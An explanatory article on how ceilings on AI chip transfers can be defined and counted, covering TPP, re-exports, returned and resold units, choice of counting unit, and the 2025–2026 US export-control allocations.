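# Capping and tracking cumulative transfers of AI chips, including returned and resold units

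## What a ceiling on AI chip transfers is for

A ceiling on AI chip transfers is a limit on the total quantity of AI computing hardware that may reach a given country, company or user. Export controls mostly work on single sales. A seller applies for a licence, and officials decide whether that buyer may have those goods. A ceiling adds a running total, with each shipment using up part of an allowance. Officials therefore need a rule for what counts as a shipment, a unit for adding shipments together, and a way to treat hardware that later breaks, is returned or is transferred again. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put ceilings into its rules in January 2025 and January 2026, and a related threshold for computing rented over a network in November 2026.

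### From chip to cluster

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is largely multiplication and addition. One example is the H100, from the US company Nvidia. It comes in two forms: a module called SXM, which draws up to 700 watts, and a card for a server's standard PCIe slot, which draws 350 (NVIDIA, 2024). Most large buyers want whole servers. Server makers mount four or eight SXM modules on a common board, and Nvidia sells its own eight-chip server, the DGX H100. A dedicated link between the chips in such a server carries 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times the speed of the PCIe connection. Data centre operators then network many servers into clusters, which are used to train large models. A shipping record of "100 units" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the units are chips or servers.

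Chips also differ in speed, and for this the US rules have a measure that officials can add up: total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gives the formula in the technical notes to ECCN 3A090, the export classification for advanced AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

with the results summed over all processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows an industry habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so that 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure a manufacturer already advertises. Bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. Including it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, coarser numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result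 counts. Speeds that depend on sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, do not count.

NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with sparsity. Without sparsity the speed is half that, 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figures give the same TPP because the speed doubles when the bit length halves. At 64 bits the speed is 67 trillion, which gives a TPP of 4,288, but this doesn't count because only the highest result is used. The PCIe version has a TPP of 12,104, nearly a quarter less than the SXM version. A server with eight SXM modules has a TPP of 126,656.

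All of these figures describe theoretical peak arithmetic performance. TPP doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, both of which affect how much useful work a cluster does.

### Exports, re-exports and transfers within a country

US rules distinguish between exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export takes a chip out of the United States. A re-export, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. A data centre owner who sells a rack of servers to another company has therefore made a transfer even if the rack does not move.

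Suppose a US seller ships an eight-chip server to a buyer in Singapore, who sends it on to a firm in Malaysia, which then sells it to a second Malaysian firm. The same eight chips have been exported, re-exported and transferred in-country, so adding up the three transactions would wrongly give twenty-four chips. Only the re-export counts toward a ceiling on Malaysia, and only the final sale counts toward a ceiling on the second Malaysian firm.

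The country a chip ships from can also decide whether a sale goes ahead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an Nvidia H200 shipped to China from the United States can get case-by-case review. If the same chip ships from a third country, officials start from a presumption of denial.

These rules can cover a chip that never enters the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a legal summary of the December 2024 controls, lists the grounds for US jurisdiction: US origin, shipment from the United States, US content above a minimum share (generally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations), and being the "direct product" of certain US technology or production equipment. The direct-product ground reaches furthest. Mondaq's *The Persistence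 Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item made wholly abroad with no American parts can come under US law because its design, its design software or the machines that made it originated in the United States.

BIS has had a direct-product rule for AI chips since October 2022, and it widened that rule in 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), sellers anywhere in the world then needed a licence to supply controlled chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or with a parent company there. Without this rule, a US ceiling would cover little more than the chips that passed through an American port. BIS has since claimed jurisdiction over some Chinese designs too. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes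 2025 guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US rules. But counting these chips is harder than claiming authority over them, because a processor that a Chinese firm makes and installs in China generates no US licence application or shipping record.

### How a ceiling differs from other controls

The older US controls rest on a performance threshold. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 per chip, less than a third of an H100's. This does not limit how many chips below the threshold a buyer may order. To stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", in words that Mondaq quotes, BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The test extended the controls to dense chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. But it also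 applies to each chip individually, so buyers may still order any number of chips that pass.

A ban is a ceiling of zero. In one respect it is easier to enforce than a higher ceiling, because finding even one chip proves a breach and nobody has to keep a total. Case-by-case licensing falls between a ban and an open market. Officials look at the buyer and intended use for each order, and may approve a hundred modest orders that they would have refused as a single application.

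A ceiling puts the sum itself into the rule. With n₁ chips of one type, n₂ of another and so on, it requires that

n₁ × TPP₁ + n₂ × TPP₂ + … ≤ C

where C is the allowance for the country, company or period. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, already asked licence applicants for this addition: they had to give the total TPP of each export item, chip by chip, with a separate application for every country that had an allocation. The small-order exception in the January 2025 rule shows the sum at work. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts it at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, in any number of shipments. That is 1,699 H100s. The 1,700th would have needed some other authorisation, though it is the same product, for the same buyer, as the first. Because the allowance renewed each January,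 the exception limited the rate at which a recipient could accumulate chips and put no limit on the eventual stock.

In practice, governments combine these instruments. The January 2026 rule sets a performance threshold (a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second), requires case-by-case review of the chips that meet it, and places a ceiling on sales to China based on sales in the United States.

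The number of chips matters because users can combine them. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, and that leading developers increase the computing power behind their largest models several-fold each year. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the duration of the run. Doubling the chips allows a run twice as large in the same time, if the network connecting them is fast enough. Ten lawful consignments of 1,000 chips can therefore become one cluster of 10,000, and a reviewer who sees each consignment separately has no reason to notice.

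A country's total is an imperfect measure of its capability, though, because ten thousand chips spread over fifty universities do not make a cluster. The total is an upper bound on the largest cluster that someone there could assemble from the counted chips, but it is weak evidence of which clusters exist. BIS dealt with part of this problem in its November 2026 rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a pooled system across several sites.

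### The case for ceilings and the case against

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given two main reasons for limiting quantities. First, its framework aimed to have the clusters that train the most advanced models built where the risk of misuse or diversion (the movement of a chip to a user or place that its authorisation does not allow) is comparatively low. Capping transfers to other countries slows the growth of such clusters there. Second, BIS held that any export of advanced models, or of the means to produce them, raises the risk of diversion, even if the buyer is vetted and in an allied country. It cited open-source reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was needed.

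The diversion argument is weaker than the cluster argument. A ceiling limits the worst case, because a country cannot leak more chips than it has received, but it does not make any individual chip harder to steal or resell. A country allowed 50,000 chips could still lose 1,000. The cluster argument concerns large totals, which a ceiling does restrain.

With its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead wanted to ensure that computing capability in the destination country does not exceed the "capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. A ceiling of this kind protects the United States' position relative to China and its domestic chip supply, and does not rest on any judgement about how much computing power in China would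 be dangerous.

Some of the case against ceilings comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself. In the 2025 framework, BIS accepted that the full economic and social benefits of advanced AI depend on vetted organisations abroad obtaining either large quantities of chips or the models themselves, and that American developers may need large clusters overseas to keep their lead. BIS capped exports anyway, which suggests that the practical dispute is over how high to set the cap.

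President Trump put the commercial objection most bluntly on the day the Commerce Department issued the November 2026 rule. He said of chips below the most advanced class that "selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The remark includes no estimate of the sales lost to limits. It also does not seem to oppose limits in general, since his administration extended licence requirements to five more countries that day.

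Another worry is that buyers will turn to other suppliers. In comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in 2023, an unnamed member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. The comment was about the October 2022 controls, which had no quantity ceiling. A ceiling could make switching more or less likely, because permitted sales keep some customers on American hardware, but a known limit gives those customers a reason to pay for a domestic alternative to cover the rest of their needs. Washington has responded by restricting chipmaking equipment as well. The December 2024 controls, in the official wording that Mondaq quotes, were meant to limit China's "ability to indigenize the production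 of advanced technologies". How much a chip ceiling achieves depends a good deal on whether those other controls work.

The controls also impose an administrative burden. One commenter told BIS in the same proceeding that the 2022 controls affected tens of millions of components and other items, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling. Another expected smaller firms to give up lawful trade out of caution. BIS disagreed that the rules were too complex, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090. For the January 2026 rule, it expected 100 more licence applications a year, with only 28.3 additional hours of paperwork in total. That figure covers filling in the applications. Exporters must also arrange independent laboratory tests in the United States, describe how the customer screens its own users, and list remote users connected with China, Russia and six other destinations.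 A ceiling adds work that an ordinary licence does not, because someone has to maintain the total for as long as the limit lasts.

### Limits agreed between states

The US rules are limits that a supplier imposes on its customers. States could also agree to limit one another, either by capping the computing power each may hold or by pooling chips in jointly run facilities. Both arrangements would require a wider count of chips than an export rule does.

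A mutual cap has to begin with an inventory of existing chips, since a state with a large undeclared stock would otherwise start with a hidden lead. The count must also include chips in the supplier's own data centres and chips that a state makes and installs at home, which never pass through customs. The parties also need an agreed way to remove failed units from the count. If states pool chips in a shared facility, inspectors can count those chips fairly easily, but the pool does not constrain a state that keeps a comparable cluster elsewhere, so the parties still need confidence about the chips outside it.

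They would also have to agree on a unit. TPP is an American regulatory measure based on the speeds manufacturers publish. A state that distrusts those figures, or whose own manufacturers publish none, would want the chips tested.

### The three US rules in brief

- **January 2025:** the framework of the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences worldwide, with a cap per country for many destinations; BIS later declined to enforce it, as Mondaq reports.
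- **January 2026:** the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case licensing of H200-class chips for China and Macau, with shipments of each product capped at 50% of its US volume.
- **November 2026:** BIS rescinded the 2025 framework and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out, began to require licences for chips bound for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) of remote computing to companies based in, or with a parent in, China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

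## Choosing what the ceiling counts and in what unit

A ceiling of 10,000 chips could apply to all chips ever shipped to a country, those that remain there, or only those still working there. It could also rise and fall with the number of chips in another country. The choice determines how many more chips a buyer can order after some of the earlier ones have broken or left the country.

### Four counting rules

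Let S stand for the chips shipped in, replacements included, X for the chips that have demonstrably left the country, D for the chips that owners have scrapped there, and L for reported losses that officials accept. With a ceiling of C, the rules are:

- **Gross count:** S ≤ C
- **Net count:** S − X ≤ C
- **Chips in place:** S − X − D − L ≤ C
- **Ratio:** S ≤ r × B, where B is the total for a reference country and r is the permitted share

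Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 chips and the country starts with none. A supplier ships in 9,000. Of these, 600 are faulty and go back to the maker abroad, which sends 600 replacements. Owners then resell 1,000 chips abroad, scrap 200 and report 100 lost.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Count | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross count | 9,000 + 600 | 9,600 | 400 |
| Net count | 9,600 − 600 − 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
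| Chips in place, loss not accepted | 8,000 − 200 | 7,800 | 2,200 |
| Chips in place, loss accepted | 7,800 − 100 | 7,700 | 2,300 |

Depending on what the ceiling counts, the same events leave room for either 400 or 2,300 more chips. Most of the difference comes from the 1,600 chips that left the country, so the counting rules for returns and resale matter much more in this example than those for scrap and losses.

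The gross count is the easiest to run. Officials need only the supplier's shipping records, and buyers cannot lower the total with later claims. If the records are complete, the count never understates the stock, because a country cannot hold more of the counted chips than it has received. But a replacement uses as much of the allowance as a new chip. In the example, the buyers ordered 9,000 working chips and have used 9,600 of the allowance. Because they can use each unit of allowance only once, they have good reason to repair chips locally, keep old ones running, and order the fastest model on sale. The count also overstates the working stock by more as chips fail. If 5% of 10,000 chips failed each year (an assumed rate), about 7,740 would still work after five years, but the gross count would still be 10,000 and no more chips could come in.

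A net count limits how many chips might still be in the country, but not how many pass through it, because owners who export old chips get the allowance back. A country at the ceiling could sell 2,000 chips abroad every year and import 2,000 newer ones. After five years it would have received 20,000 chips, though its net count need never have exceeded 10,000. Whether this matters depends on where the old chips go, because a ceiling on one country doesn't restrict the next buyer. A net count also gives owners a reason to export scrap. Destroying a chip at home restores no allowance, so the owners of the 200 scrapped chips would do better to ship them to a recycler abroad, which would cut the net count to 7,800. Customs officers would then have to judge whether chips exported as scrap really are unusable.

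Counting the chips in place comes closest to measuring the computing power a country has today. It allows the same unlimited throughput as a net count, but it also gives owners a reason to report false losses. Suppose the 100 "lost" chips are running in another building. The recorded count is 7,700, so the owners add 2,300 new chips, and 10,100 chips are at work under a ceiling of 10,000. A single false report of that size hardly matters, but the same report every year for ten years would hide 1,000 chips. Even honest owners have less reason to guard their chips if a theft loses them money but none of their allowance. Officials can remove these incentives by never subtracting losses, which gives the figure of 7,800, but owners who really were robbed then lose both the chips and the allowance.

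A ratio limits one country's chips relative to another's but does not fix the absolute quantity. If r is 50% and the reference country has received 20,000 chips, the limit is 10,000. If the reference country receives 20,000 more, the limit doubles, although nothing has changed in the capped country. A seller who wants to export more therefore has a reason to count sales in the reference country generously, since every two chips counted there allow one more to be sold to the capped country. The January 2026 US rule on sales to China takes this form. Its limit may not grow much, however. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) points out that American purchases of the H200 have largely levelled off as buyers moved to faster chips.

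With a ratio, officials still have to choose between gross, net and in-place counts, and the result means little unless they use the same count for both countries. Suppose the limit is half the reference country's total, and that country has received 20,000 chips and retired 6,000. Comparing the 7,800 chips in place in the example with half of the 20,000 received leaves room for 2,200 more. Comparing the gross count of 9,600 with half of the 14,000 that still work puts the capped country 2,600 over the limit.

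The net count also depends on whether the ceiling applies to a country or to a company. If the owners had resold the 1,000 chips to a firm in the same country, the country's net count would be 9,000 instead of 8,000, because the chips would not have left. If a single company had owned all the chips and sold those 1,000, its net count would still fall to 8,000. Under company ceilings alone, a country's total can grow with every new company that qualifies for an allowance.

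No single count limits both the number of chips in place and the number shipped in each year. A ceiling on chips in place, combined with a looser annual limit on gross shipments, would probably work best. The ceiling might be 10,000 chips, for example, and the annual limit 3,000. Owners could still replace failed chips, but sham exports or falsely reported losses could not be used to bring in more than 3,000 chips in any one year.

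### Units

All of these formulas work with any quantity officials can add up. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical means for verifying international AI agreements, lists total computation, processing speed and total processing performance (TPP) as possible measures. It adds that an agreement must specify which types of chip the parties will track. The survey covers AI accelerators and leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. It leaves open whether these could also be used to break an agreement. A ceiling with the same scope would not count consumer graphics chips, which would give buyers a reason to try clusters of them.

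Total computation measures what a training run consumes, but it depends on how people use the chips. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed (again an assumption) would need about 292 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to control the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained with more than that amount of computation. The same chips in a warehouse would perform no operations. A ceiling on transfers has to apply before anyone knows how the chips will be used, so it must be based on a property of the hardware.

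The simplest such property is the number of chips. An inspector can check it by opening a server, without trusting any data sheet. Its weakness is that chips differ so much in speed and memory. The table compares four Nvidia products: the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay under the 2023 US thresholds; the H100 and H200, both from the Hopper generation; and the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed. The table uses Nvidia's own speed and memory figures, rounded. The last two columns give how many of each chip would fit under a ceiling equal to 10,000 H100s, measured first in TPP and then in memory bandwidth.

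| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips allowed, by TPP | Chips allowed, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 66,858 | 8,375 |
| H100 (SXM) | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 | 10,000 | 6,979 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 180 | 8,000 | 4,397 | 4,187 |

Under a ceiling of 10,000 chips, a buyer who chose B200s would get fifteen times the TPP of a buyer who chose H20s. A buyer could also replace 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B200s, which would more than double the arithmetic performance without changing the count. The rule also has to define a chip, because a B200 is two pieces of silicon in one package. It has to state that the package is the unit, or manufacturers will gain from putting more silicon in each one.

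TPP removes the advantage of choosing faster chips, so it suits a ceiling better than a chip count does. But it leaves out memory. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that TechCrunch equated the threshold in the November 2026 rule with about 750 Hopper chips, whether H100s or H200s. An operator with 750 H200s would have 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth than one with 750 H100s.

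Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, and it matters most when a trained model is answering users. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each one. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second however fast the chip does arithmetic. The limit is 57 for an H20, 69 for an H200 and 114 for a B200. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 on this task, although it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. Its advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. Arithmetic speed usually matters more in training, where chips process large batches of data, and the H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 there.

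TPP is a reasonable unit for a ceiling that aims to limit training, but a bad one for a ceiling that aims to limit the use of finished models. A buyer could fill a TPP ceiling worth 10,000 H100s with 66,858 H20s, which together have eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s, though it is unclear whether anyone would pay for, house and power that many. For the B200, the two units give nearly the same limit, 4,397 chips by TPP and 4,187 by memory bandwidth, because Nvidia raised arithmetic speed and bandwidth by similar factors. The limits differ most for chips that are strong on one measure and weak on the other, and a threshold in a single unit gives manufacturers a reason to make such chips.

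Memory bandwidth can also serve as a unit. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, between a chip and its memory chips, whether or not they share its package. Including both cases prevents a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by moving its memory into or out of the package. The rule requires laboratory tests of both TPP and bandwidth, which the laboratory may run on a sample it picks from each batch. If bandwidth were the only unit, though, buyers would have a reason to choose chips with fast arithmetic and modest memory bandwidth, the reverse of the incentive that TPP alone would create.

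The H100-equivalent expresses these quantities in a unit that is easier to picture. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. The unit is TPP divided by a constant, so it has the same merits and faults as TPP. Nvidia's own figures imply a constant of 15,832, which makes a difference of five chips on a ceiling of 10,000. That is trivial, but parties to an agreement could avoid arguing over it by annexing a list with one agreed value for every chip model.

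Equivalents can also obscure which conversion method was used. CNAS converted AMD's MI325X sales to 97,000 H200s by comparing 8-bit speeds, but converted Huawei's chips by TPP. Both methods ignore memory. The draft treaty includes it by applying its rules for large clusters to any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Ten H200s exceed the memory limit, as do 14 H20s, even though the H20s have only 13% of the TPP needed to exceed the computing limit.

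Customs forms already record monetary value, but money is the worst of the five units for setting a ceiling. If chips cost $30,000 each, a ceiling of $1 billion admits 33,333 of them. If the price falls to $20,000, the same ceiling admits 50,000. A dollar ceiling would thus loosen as chips became more plentiful and their price fell. A seller could also shift part of the price into a service contract to lower the counted value. Officials would also have to decide whether to count the 25% charge that the United States takes on H200s bound for China. At $30,000 a chip, including it would cut the number admitted from 33,333 to 26,666.

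There seems to be a strong case for setting two limits, one in TPP and one in memory or memory bandwidth, because each covers what the other misses. Officials would still have to count individual chips, since chips can be returned, resold or lost one at a time. They could then calculate both totals from the model of each chip on the list.

### Whether an ageing chip should count for less

An H100 sold in 2023 performs as many operations per second in 2026, but it ranks lower against newer chips. CNAS estimates that American computing power has historically grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed stock of 10,000 chips would shrink in two years to a ninth of its original size relative to the American total. Old chips also use more electricity per operation than new ones. Counting older chips for less would reflect these changes and let owners buy new equipment without first destroying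 hardware that a university or hospital could still use.

One way to apply a discount is to multiply each chip's weight by a fixed factor every year. With a factor of 0.8, a three-year-old chip counts as 0.8³, or 0.512. A stock of 10,000 three-year-old chips then counts as 5,120 and leaves room for 4,880 new ones.

But the old chips are still running, so after that purchase the country has 14,880 working chips under a ceiling of 10,000. If the owners top up annually instead, the weighted stock falls from 10,000 to 8,000 each year and they add 2,000 chips. If none failed, they would have 30,000 working chips after ten years. Some would fail, but a count of chips in place already removes those, so the discount would count the same wear twice. Software improvements are another reason not to discount, since they let the same chips train better models than before.

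Whether to discount older chips depends on why the ceiling exists. If the concern is a country's absolute computing power, for instance because a cluster of a certain size could train a dangerous model, a chip's age doesn't matter as long as it works. If the concern is one country's lead over another, the relative decline of old chips matters, but a ceiling set as a ratio to the reference country's total already accounts for it. The limit rises as that total grows, and nobody has to agree on a rate of ageing. Governments can also raise a fixed ceiling openly. The January 2025 framework did this for approved companies, with a published schedule of rising limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security based on the expected growth of the largest training clusters. A discount for age has much the same effect as such a schedule, but outsiders can less easily see how much extra hardware it allows.

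### The period

A limit on shipments needs a time period. With a calendar year, the total resets to zero each January. This is easy to administer, but a buyer can take 10,000 chips in December and another 10,000 in January, and so receive 20,000 within a few weeks under an annual limit of 10,000. A rolling window prevents this because officials count everything shipped during the previous 365 days. However, the remaining allowance changes from day to day as older shipments drop out of the total, so a seller needs an up-to-date figure before each shipment.

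Neither version limits the stock. At 10,000 chips a year, a country can receive 50,000 in five years. Only a cumulative count without an end date limits the total a country can ever receive. If that count is gross, it eventually blocks all further transfers, including replacements for worn-out chips. Governments that choose a cumulative gross count will come under pressure to raise the ceiling when the early chips begin to fail.

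A limit on chips in place applies at every date, not to a total over a period. If a rule sets such a limit "for 2025 to 2027", the years are only how long the figure stays valid. Adding up each year's shipments doesn't measure the number of chips in place, so officials who check compliance that way can miss a breach. If a country receives 6,000 chips in each of two years, neither year's total reaches 10,000, but the country has exceeded a ceiling of 10,000 chips in place unless at least 2,000 have gone.

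The rule should also specify whether buyers may carry over unused allowance. If a country receives 6,000 of its 10,000 allowed chips this year, carry-over would let it receive 14,000 next year. This is fairer to a buyer whose data centre is running late, but it also lets a buyer get enough chips for a large cluster all at once, which an annual limit was probably meant to prevent.

### Chips already in the country

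The worked example assumed that the country had no chips when the ceiling took effect. Suppose it already had 6,000 working chips. It would then have 13,800 in place rather than 7,800. If officials count only later shipments, the country can still reach 16,000 by filling the remaining room. If they include the old stock, it is already 3,800 over the ceiling.

The January 2025 framework counted only new shipments, starting from its effective date of 13 January. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, so the early start removed much of the incentive to rush shipments during those four months. Stockpiling before the announcement is harder to prevent, and if the count starts from zero, none of the stockpiled chips count toward the ceiling.

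Starting the count from zero also causes errors when old chips leave the country. If owners sell 1,000 of the original 6,000 abroad and officials subtract them from a count that never included them, the net count falls to −1,000, and the country may import 11,000 chips under a ceiling of 10,000. Officials can prevent this by subtracting a chip only if it was previously counted, but they must be able to tell individual chips apart to do so.

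Counting chips that have already been sold toward the ceiling requires an inventory of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should start one before any agreement exists, because these chips lack sophisticated built-in mechanisms that would help locate them. It recommends tracking the resale of H100s closely and requiring large computing providers to report where their data centres are. It also suggests tax incentives for universities and start-ups to move their chips into large data centres, so that fewer operators would have to take part in a later count, though it accepts that concentrating chips may not be politically feasible. Starting early seems sound, since each unrecorded resale makes the eventual inventory harder.

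Without an inventory, officials would have to estimate, as CNAS did for the H200. It started from the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and judged from the H200's launch date that about two million of them were H200s. A 10% error in that figure would be 200,000 chips, which may be tolerable in a policy analysis but is twenty times the ceiling in the example.

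A government can also make existing users apply for permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, requires this of data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other covered companies. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The applications should give officials a list of existing activity, but only from operators who come forward.

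### The moment of counting

Weeks or months can pass after officials approve a sale before the chips start running. The country in the earlier example has 7,800 chips in place and room for 2,200 more. Officials license all 2,200. By the end of the year, the supplier has shipped 1,500, of which 1,200 have arrived and 700 are running.

| Moment of counting | Count | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 10,000 | 0 |
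| Shipment | 9,300 | 700 |
| Arrival | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Installation | 8,500 | 1,500 |

Counting at the licence is the safest way to stay under the ceiling, because officials control the total and never promise more than the allowance. But a cancelled order still takes up allowance that someone else could use. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted at the licence in 2025. To keep speculative applications from filling the allocations, it required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to one year.

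The exporter and the supplying country's customs service both record shipments, so the supplying country can count shipped chips on its own. But these records give the declared destination, and some consignments end up elsewhere. Arrival records are better evidence of where the chips are, but the importing country's customs service has to share them, and a country that resents the ceiling has little reason to do so.

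Counting chips when they are installed is the riskiest option, even though that is when they add to computing capacity. In the example, officials would see room for 1,500 more chips, license them, and end up with 11,500 once all the chips were installed. Owners could also keep uncounted chips in a warehouse indefinitely, then switch on a large cluster within weeks. Some uninstalled chips can reasonably be exempted, such as those at a factory that builds servers for export. The 2025 framework left such chips out of the country totals, but it required whoever exported, re-exported or transferred them to keep a record of what entered and left each facility and to update it at least every six months.

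Officials can count chips in stages. They can reserve allowance when they grant a licence, convert the reservation to a final count when the chips arrive, and release it if the licence expires unused. Public bodies budget this way, recording committed and spent money separately. In the example, the records would show 9,000 chips counted and 1,000 reserved, leaving none to license. If the buyer cancelled the 700 chips that had not yet shipped, that allowance would become available again.

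Some limits apply to how chips are used, so counting chips at any of these moments is not enough. The threshold in the November 2026 rule applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to companies the rule covers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the control also reaches changes of use after the original export. A data centre that signs a large Chinese customer can therefore cross the threshold years after its chips arrived, without any new shipment for officials to count.

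## The 2025 US country allocations and their rule on lost and resold chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped how much AI computing power most countries could obtain under US export rules. Some passages count licences and others count chips in place, so a country's remaining allocation after owners lose or resell chips depends on which passage is applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted foreign destinations into three groups. In 18 low-risk destinations, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, local companies could generally buy without a licence or a numerical limit once they certified that they would not pass the chips to prohibited users. BIS asked to see the certificate only if a buyer was receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. China, Macau and other destinations under a US arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial. All other countries got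 a ceiling, including India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, as well as some members of the European Union, such as Poland, Portugal and Austria.

### Allowances for countries and companies

Each country in the capped group could receive a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 49,898 H100s. BIS would presume approval up to that figure and apply a "policy of denial" beyond it. The allocation did not vary by country, so India and Malta had the same amount. If a government gave the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise its allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 99,800 H100s. No country was on the list for the higher allocation when BIS published the rule.

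Companies could get much more by applying for approval as a "validated end user". A national approval covered one company in one country and came with its own allowance, which rose on a fixed schedule:

| Quarter | Allowance (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
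| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Every figure is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, so BIS evidently started from round numbers of H100s. It aimed to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The figures limit the total installed base, so a company with 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026 could add only 50,000 in 2027 to reach that year's limit of 320,000. From the second quarter of 2026, each approved company's limit would have risen by 791 million TPP a quarter, slightly more than a whole country could receive in three years.

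These company allowances did not count toward the country's allocation, and the rule set no limit on the number of approved companies. With three approved companies, a country could have held nearly 16 billion TPP in 2027, equivalent to about a million H100s and twenty times its own allocation. The 790 million TPP therefore limited only what buyers without an approval could import, and the country's total computing power had no cap. BIS intended some of this pressure to seek approval, and wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for it.

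The rule is unclear about a US company without an approval that orders chips for a data centre in, say, Malaysia. One paragraph presumes approval for any company headquartered in a low-risk destination, but another applies Malaysia's allocation to every order bound for Malaysia. According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page of answers to common questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), any TPP that BIS approves under a licence counts against the host country's allocation. The page does not make clear whether BIS would have refused the US company's order once Malaysia's allocation was full.

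### Limits as a share of a company's own chips

Operators based in the United States or the 18 low-risk destinations could apply for a universal approval, which covered data centres in any country outside the embargoed group. The limits were percentages of the total TPP owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. An operator could place at most 25% of this total outside the United States and the low-risk destinations, with at most 7% in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

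An American company with a million H100s could thus put 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in capped countries, with at most 70,000 in any one capped country. A single company of this size could therefore put more chips in Malaysia than Malaysia's own allocation allowed.

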